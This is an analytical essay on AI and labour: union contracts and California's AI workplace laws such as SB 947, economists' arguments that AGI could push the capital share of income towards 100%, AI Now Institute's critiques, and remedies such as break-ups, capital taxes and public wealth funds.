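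In the clearest test so far, an arbitrator ruled in late 2025 that the news organisation Politico had broken its union contract by introducing AI tools without the promised notice, bargaining and human oversight. The union did not have to prove that anyone had lost a job. In May 2025, SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the US labour board over an AI version of Darth Vader's voice in the video game Fortnite. The family of the actor James Earl Jones had approved the voice, but the union complained that the company had replaced performers' work without bargaining, an issue the family's consent could not settle. These two cases show that unions can use such clauses and bargaining rights, but they provide little evidence of how often employers comply.

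Few American workers have such clauses. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, unions represented about 16 million US employees in 2024, or 11%, and fewer than 6% of private-sector employees belonged to one. SAG-AFTRA has about 160,000 members, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA and AMPTP Reach Tentative Agreement* (2026). Together with the WGA's members, they make up roughly 0.1% of US employees. Warehouse workers and ride-hailing drivers, whose treatment Kak and Myers West describe at greatest length, mostly have no union contract, so unions have also sought legal protections.

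### California's "No Robo Bosses" law

In 2025 the California legislature passed SB 7, which Senator Jerry McNerney wrote and supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act. It would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. By the time it passed, amendments had removed provisions letting workers appeal a decision and sue, according to the California Special Districts Association (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed it that October. In his veto message, which HR Dive quoted, he objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools".

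McNerney returned in 2026 with SB 947, which passed the Senate 28 to 10 and the Assembly 53 to 14, according to his office. Newsom signed it on 30 September, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains to employers that the new law bars them from using an automated system as the sole basis for disciplining or dismissing someone. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person check its output against evidence such as personnel files, the employee's work or witness interviews. If the evidence does not support the output, the employer may not act on it. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on software. This meets Newsom's objection by limiting notices to people who have been disciplined or dismissed.

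The bill lost a good deal on its way through the legislature, as its successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show.

| Provision | Earlier versions | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | "Workers", including those whose accounts a platform deactivates | "Employees" facing discipline or dismissal |
| Access to data | A copy of the previous 12 months' data | A description of the data |
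| Workers' right to sue | Yes | No |
| Labor Commissioner | Must enforce the law | May enforce the law |
| Civil penalty | $500 per violation | $500 per violation |

The change from "workers" to "employees" probably excludes most ride-hailing drivers, whom California law lets companies treat as independent contractors. A $500 penalty is trivial for a large employer, although the Labor Commissioner can also order it to reinstate a worker. Because the requirements apply only when an employer relies "primarily" on software, an employer that calls its software one factor among several does not have to check the decision or notify the worker, and a dismissed worker has no easy way to prove otherwise.

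Unions with a contract may waive the law if the contract includes its own protection against AI oversight. An employer that wants simpler rules therefore has to offer the union something in return for the waiver.

SB 947 was one of nine AI bills that unions urged Newsom to sign, telling him that their support for his expected presidential run would depend on the bills. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that the unions won seven. According to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), these include bans on AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms and on software that infers workers' emotions, both of which Kak and Myers West had recommended in 2023. Merchant (2026) reports in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* that Newsom vetoed a bill to protect nurses who challenge unsafe AI and another that would have given public-sector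 unions 45 days' notice before an employer bought or introduced AI affecting their members.

The outcome complicates the critics' claim that economic power becomes political power. According to the unions, technology companies and business groups spent millions of dollars opposing the bills, but they lost most of the important votes. They may still have influenced the bills' contents. Merchant notes that sponsors scaled some bills down to get them passed, though the public record does not show which cuts the industry obtained and which the sponsors would have made anyway.

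### Use and ownership

Someone who accepts the argument about computing power could object that contracts and workplace laws govern how employers use AI but don't address the main problem, which is that the same few companies still own the models and data centres.

The objection is strongest on training data. Studios own most scripts, so the WGA cannot sue an AI developer for copying them. It can only urge the studios to sue, or to "come off the sidelines", as the guild's magazine Written By puts it. The developers did not sign the writers' contract. The actors' clause on training licences applies only when an unaffiliated company pays a producer. Amazon owns a film studio and trains AI models, so under that wording it could train its own models on the studio's films without telling the union.

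Unions reply that workers need power of their own, whoever owns the technology. *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* argues that workers need "countervailing power" as employers introduce AI. The brief comes from the Economic Policy Institute, a research group close to the labour movement, and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation. The argument seems right about power over work. If regulators split Amazon into five companies, each could still run its warehouses with the same software, and an employer can manage staff with an open-weight model as easily as with a closed one. Workers can also gain a share of the income through bargaining, without any ownership, as some do through residuals.

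The reply does not address the objection about the AI market. The writers' contract was not meant to make AI developers less dependent on their cloud providers, and no clause in it does so. Unions have other ways to address this, and the California federation also backed a state law against monopolies that push down wages. Whether bargaining would remain effective if AI could do nearly all of the work is a separate question about the future distribution of income.

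### From refusal to partnership

Unions disagree about how closely to work with the AI industry. In December 2023 the AFL-CIO partnered with Microsoft to share information about AI with union leaders, bring workers' views to the company's developers and shape policy on skills. Microsoft also agreed to a neutrality framework for employees who want to join a union. This was a real concession in an industry where Amazon, as Kak and Myers West recount, once hired Pinkerton agents to spy on warehouse workers and organisers. Video-game testers at Microsoft's subsidiary ZeniMax had organised under an earlier agreement of this kind, and in December 2023 they won a right to notice and bargaining when AI might affect their work.

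The AFL-CIO has since put more weight on legislation. In its "workers first" programme of October 2025, it called for stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI at work and a role for workers in developing the technology. A companion to the brief on bargaining covers unemployment insurance, so the federation now has proposals on job loss as well as on power over work. By October 2026 its president, Liz Shuler, was calling AI the greatest threat to jobs in a very long time, according to Arbetsvärlden's *Trump och facket krockar om AI inför mellanårsvalet* (2026).

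Some unions refuse particular technologies outright. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts struck in October 2024 and kept a ban on fully automated port equipment in the contract that followed. The American Federation of Teachers has combined cooperation with criticism. In 2025 it announced a $23 million training academy with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its president, Randi Weingarten, has also called for strict safety rules and warned of rogue AI agents, in VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*. Arria (2026) reports in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* that union leaders who embrace AI have met resistance from their own members.

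The sharpest division comes from the kind of work members do. Mills Rodrigo (2026) observes in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that many unions see reasons to back the industry. Hsu and Martin (2026) report in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* that the building trades already profit from the data-centre boom. For an electricians' union, the short-term construction work is the reason to support a new data centre. The AI Now Institute wants local campaigns to slow the boom, and one of its complaints is that companies often fail to separate this temporary work from permanent posts when they advertise a data centre's jobs.

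## Corporate power today and the future share of income going to capital

The tech-power critics ask who controls AI now. Some economists ask what would happen to incomes if companies built artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. They argue that most income could then go to owners of assets and very little to workers. Both groups warn that AI concentrates wealth or power, so readers can easily mistake evidence for one view for evidence for the other.

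### Three quantities

Economists measure market concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of a market and adding up the squares. The capital share is the part of total income that goes to owners of assets, which equals 1 minus the ratio of total pay to total income. Neither figure measures how widely people own those assets.

An invented example shows how far the three can diverge. Two economies each have a total income of $10 million a year and 100 people, all of whom work for equal pay. In one, three equal firms make everything and need a lot of labour. In the other, twenty equal firms run almost entirely on machines.

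| | Three firms | Twenty firms |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared market shares | 3 × 33.3² = 3,333 | 20 × 5² = 500 |
| Total pay | $6 million | $0.5 million |
| Capital share | 40% | 95% |
| If one person owns all the capital: owner's income | $4,060,000 | $9,505,000 |
| If one person owns all the capital: everyone else's income | $60,000 | $5,000 |
| If all 100 own equal parts: each person's income | $100,000 | $100,000 |

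A competition authority would worry about the three-firm economy, since the 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated. But with a single owner, most people are twelve times poorer in the twenty-firm economy. Equal ownership would remove the difference in incomes, although customers in the three-firm economy would still have only three suppliers.

Trammell and Patel (2025) note in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that two private firms produce 60–80% of America's carrots, which adds very little to income inequality because carrots account for such a small part of national income. Concentration still has some effect on the capital share, since a firm with few rivals can charge more and its owners keep the extra profit. If that happened across many large industries, the capital share would rise.

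### The argument about AGI

Trammell and Patel make no claim about when AGI will arrive. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI and robots become good substitutes for labour in making almost everything people value.
2. Machines can then multiply without running short of workers to operate them, so the capital share approaches 100%.
3. People without capital can no longer catch up by working, while the richest save more and earn higher returns.
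4. Governments do not redistribute heavily.

It follows that nearly everything eventually belongs to the people who were richest at the transition, or to their heirs.

The second premise reverses the usual pattern. Extra capital has tended to lower the return on capital and raise wages, because a worker with two hands gets little from a third hammer. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been a close substitute for labour in the United States. The capital share in rich countries has historically stayed between 20% and 40%, though by one measure it recently reached 44% in American business. Trammell and Patel's prediction depends on AI ending the usual pattern, and past data cannot show that it will.

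*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models this change by dividing all work into small tasks, which machines take over in order of complexity. Labour stays scarce, and wages stay high, as long as the amount of capital per worker exceeds the ratio of automated tasks to remaining ones. That ratio is 1.5 when machines can do 60% of tasks, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. At 100%, no amount of capital is enough. Wages thus depend on whether investment keeps up with automation, and they can collapse before machines can do everything. In a simulation that reaches full automation in 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before full automation, and output goes on to grow by 18% a year. If AI instead automates many tasks at once but leaves a long tail of harder ones, wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year.

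Workers' share of income can fall while their pay rises. Suppose people always have some work left, but the proportion of tasks only they can do shrinks by 12% a year. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, long-run wage growth is twice the gap between 18% and this rate, or 12% a year. Output grows by 18% a year, so workers get richer while their share of income falls towards zero. (The paper gives the limit of labour's share in this case as one, but its growth rates imply zero.) Wages collapse only if the proportion shrinks by more than 18% a year.

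Korinek and Suh assume a single household that does all the work and owns all the capital, so their model cannot show a collapse in wages making workers poorer than owners. The third premise therefore needs separate evidence, which Trammell and Patel take from American wealth data. The richest 1% of households own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. About half of what the poorer half owns is housing, which would be of little use to an economy of robot factories.

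Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Dos Capital* that the argument tacitly assumes the world will keep supporting human beings. The argument also assumes that governments will keep enforcing human property rights through an enormous economic change.

### AI Now's reply

The AI Now Institute had published its own criticism of AGI earlier in 2025, in "The AGI Mythology", a chapter of *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025). The chapter focuses less on future incomes than on how talk of AGI helps the industry today. In their account, if AGI is coming no matter who builds it, governments have an excuse to wait and investors have a reason to keep paying for data centres. The prospect of AGI can also justify almost any harm. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, for example, dismissed AI's effect on the climate on the grounds that people are not set up to coordinate a solution.

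Brennan and colleagues add that predictions about AGI treat workers as "collateral damage" of a great transformation rather than as people who should help decide how it happens. Aya Ibrahim, a senior fellow at the AI Now Institute, made the same complaint to NBC News in August 2026.

These claims are mostly about who benefits from a prediction, which can be true even if someone profits from it. Trammell and Patel could accept them all and still expect the capital share to rise. The objection to inevitability does bear on their first premise, because people might choose not to build machines that replace labour. The economist Daron Acemoglu wants "pro-worker" AI that complements people, as Angelo (2026) reports in Fortune. Trammell and Patel think no such policy could last, because employers gain more from replacing workers as wages rise.

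In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, a government that wanted the fastest wage growth would leave automation alone for about 14 years and then slow it down. Wages would keep growing instead of collapsing, but the economy would forgo more and more output, eventually almost all of what full automation could have produced. The industry's course is therefore not inevitable in their model, but a country that slowed automation by itself would grow much more slowly than others.

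AI Now's claim that talk of AGI distracts from present harms is harder to test. In 2026, when superintelligence was often in the news, California enacted most of the AI bills that unions wanted, so lawmakers there were not completely distracted.

The critics have kept to this position. El Mostrador's October profile *Meredith Whittaker* (2026) describes Whittaker as questioning apocalyptic predictions about AI and warning about its negligent use. In June, Whittaker told Bloomberg that chatbots "are not conscious beings" and that AI agents with access to people's messages and credit cards amount to surveillance, according to The Next Web's *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'*. In November, Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, distinguished real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims", in the words of the AI Now Institute's *Press Archives*.

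Brennan and colleagues want good jobs, a broader safety net for workers whose jobs companies automate, and investment in public goods so that technology does not depend on large private companies. The AI Now Institute's *Promote an Economic Agenda That Decenters AI* also calls for investment in industries that provide good jobs. The five strategies in the 2025 roadmap include neither basic income nor public ownership of AI companies, and AI Now is wary of "public-interest AI" as a reason to give the industry public money. Other opponents of the industry go further, such as the journalist Spencer Ackerman, who calls for governments to take over the AI companies in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026).

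### Doubts about what AI can do

Brennan and colleagues also argued in 2025 that AI systems often "fail profoundly at even basic tasks" in real use. They cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. They dismissed FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as measuring only a narrow ability to answer closed-ended questions.

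Advances in AI have since made much of this outdated. Models reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). AI Now had already called that test a poor measure, so a high score would not settle the matter. Unsolved problems are better evidence, because nobody has the answers in advance. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture underlying many other results in computer science, and supplied a machine-checked proof.

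Khlaaf's doubts about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company said was too dangerous for public release, also look weaker now. According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf called the announcement "a marketing post" and objected that outsiders could not check Anthropic's claims. The objection was fair when Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. But that month the UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos could break into its small test network, and in December the institute reported that two newer OpenAI models had broken into its hardest one.

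The complaint about reliability holds up better. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested models on questions that people find easy. The five best models answered at least 96% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, including on slightly altered versions. Models are further behind on physical work. In a November 2026 test by the firm Artificial Analysis, the best general-purpose model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at tasks with a simulated humanoid robot. The first premise of the AGI argument therefore remains a forecast, though a more plausible one than in 2025.

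AI Now made mistakes about what AI can do, but its argument about power still holds. Brennan and colleagues say that AI industry dominance would harm the public "whether or not the technology even works well", and people will depend more on AI that does. Their remedy is to reject large-scale AI. The public would lose little by doing so if this AI consisted of chatbots that make things up, but Microsoft reported in October 2026 that its diagnostic system solved 83% of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for doctors with reference materials. If systems like this work as well in hospitals, rejecting them would harm patients.

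### If employers no longer need workers

AI Now calls worker organising "the clearest path" to protecting people and institutions from AI. Strikes work because employers lose money when people stop working, but an employer whose machines could do everything would lose very little. TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* calls work most people's "primary bargaining chip", and warns that a basic income could dramatically change how citizens take part in society. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns that whole societies would also have less incentive to care about people they do not need as workers.

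Workers would lose their bargaining power at different times. In the version of Korinek and Suh's model where workers differ in skill, a shrinking minority who can still do the hardest tasks earn more and more, while everyone else's wages collapse. A union of that minority could be very strong, but it would represent few people.

This gives unions a reason to act early. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, told Vox in November 2025 that unions had been able to set terms for how employers use AI, "and whether it gets used at all". But a contract expires after a few years, and an employer that no longer needs its workers has little reason to renew it. Workers who lose their jobs can still vote for legal protections, which stay in force until the legislature repeals them.

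Votes might not be enough. One theory holds that democracy spread because industrial workers had economic power. If so, it could weaken when they lose that power. Trammell and Patel reply that people can also have political power because they can disrupt society, and that a country could deliberately preserve this power, just as office workers go to the gym because their jobs no longer keep them fit. They concede that a government with a robot army could suppress a revolt much more easily. Their reply shows at most that democracy could survive without workers' bargaining power, and it doesn't explain how anyone would make sure that it did.

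### Would today's owners keep their lead?

If the third premise is right, today's ownership rules matter greatly, because the transition would preserve whatever inequality existed when it began. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises a simple version of the argument, in which everyone has equally good AI investment advice, so everyone's capital grows at the same rate and nobody can move up.

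Trammell and Patel expect the gap to widen, partly because many of the fastest-growing companies stay private. Private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today, and most people cannot invest in them. Ordinary investors, for example, could not buy Anthropic's shares on the stock market until 2026, after Amazon and Google had already made large unrealized gains on their stakes.

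The same companies would not necessarily stay dominant. Korinek and Suh find that compute can earn very high returns while it is scarce, but that investors then build more until it earns no more than other capital. That could take a long time, but owning a data centre does not give a company a permanent claim on the economy's income. Trammell and Patel note that the developers of new technologies have usually kept less of the gains than other people. Most of the growth from railways went to people who traded goods by rail, and much less went to the railways' owners.

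A wealthy family can move its money from a declining company to a rising one. Personal fortunes could therefore last much longer than the dominance of Microsoft or Nvidia, and a policy aimed only at those companies would not address those fortunes.

### Break-ups, taxes and shared ownership

| Remedy | Market concentration | Capital share before tax | Ownership of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-up or merger ban | Falls, or stops rising | Falls if competition reduces profits | Changes little |
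| Tax on capital, with the proceeds paid out as assets | No direct effect | Little direct effect | Becomes wider |
| Public wealth fund that pays citizens a dividend | No direct effect | Little direct effect | Becomes wider |

Structural remedies such as break-ups can do little to change who owns companies, as happened with Standard Oil. When the US Supreme Court broke it up in 1911, its shareholders received shares in each of the successors. The shares rose in price, and John D. Rockefeller became richer. Customers may still gain from a break-up, and the critics never aimed only to equalise incomes. Myers West says in the AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy* that the push to put AI everywhere gives companies powers that go "way beyond just deepening their pockets".

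Trammell and Patel favour a steeply progressive tax on capital, with especially high rates on large inheritances and subsidies for small ones. Its main weakness is that investors can shift their capital to countries with lower taxes. If capital earns 5% a year, an investor who puts all new money into a lower-tax country needs around a decade to have twice as much there as in the higher-tax country. At 100% a year, which they think possible after full automation, this would take no more than a year. The tax would therefore need international agreement at the time when a country could gain most by breaking it. Land cannot move, but land and other natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, so a tax on them could not limit inequality by itself.

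Several American proposals are more modest. In *Why We Need to Tax AI*, Warren (2026) proposes taxing AI and investing the money in people. Representative Greg Casar would spend the revenue on creating jobs and objects to basic income as an excuse for mass unemployment, a position close to AI Now's emphasis on work. A proposal in Semafor for an "AI Dividend" would pay Americans from a tax on AI use and from government stakes in AI companies once the economy met certain conditions. Ryan Bourne of the libertarian Cato Institute replied that such a policy would be premature and too costly. The conditions partly answer the charge that it is premature, since the government would pay nothing until they were met.

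In an April 2026 document, OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported that Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode contrasted the document with Leading the Future, a political group whose biggest donor is OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group was opposing Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who wrote New York's AI safety law. A wealth fund could still be a good idea, but citizens would depend on politicians to finance it, and AI companies spend heavily on elections.

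The best case for structural remedies, even for someone who cares only about the distribution of income, is that a tax on capital would be easier to pass if breaking up the largest companies reduced their political influence. But wealthy individuals such as Brockman could keep making political donations after a break-up.

Shared ownership also creates a political problem, because a government that owns shares in AI companies earns more when they do and so has a reason to regulate them lightly. A fund with a small stake in every listed company would have a weaker conflict of interest, and its managers would not need to guess which companies will earn the most after AGI. But it would exclude private companies, where Trammell and Patel expect much of the growth.
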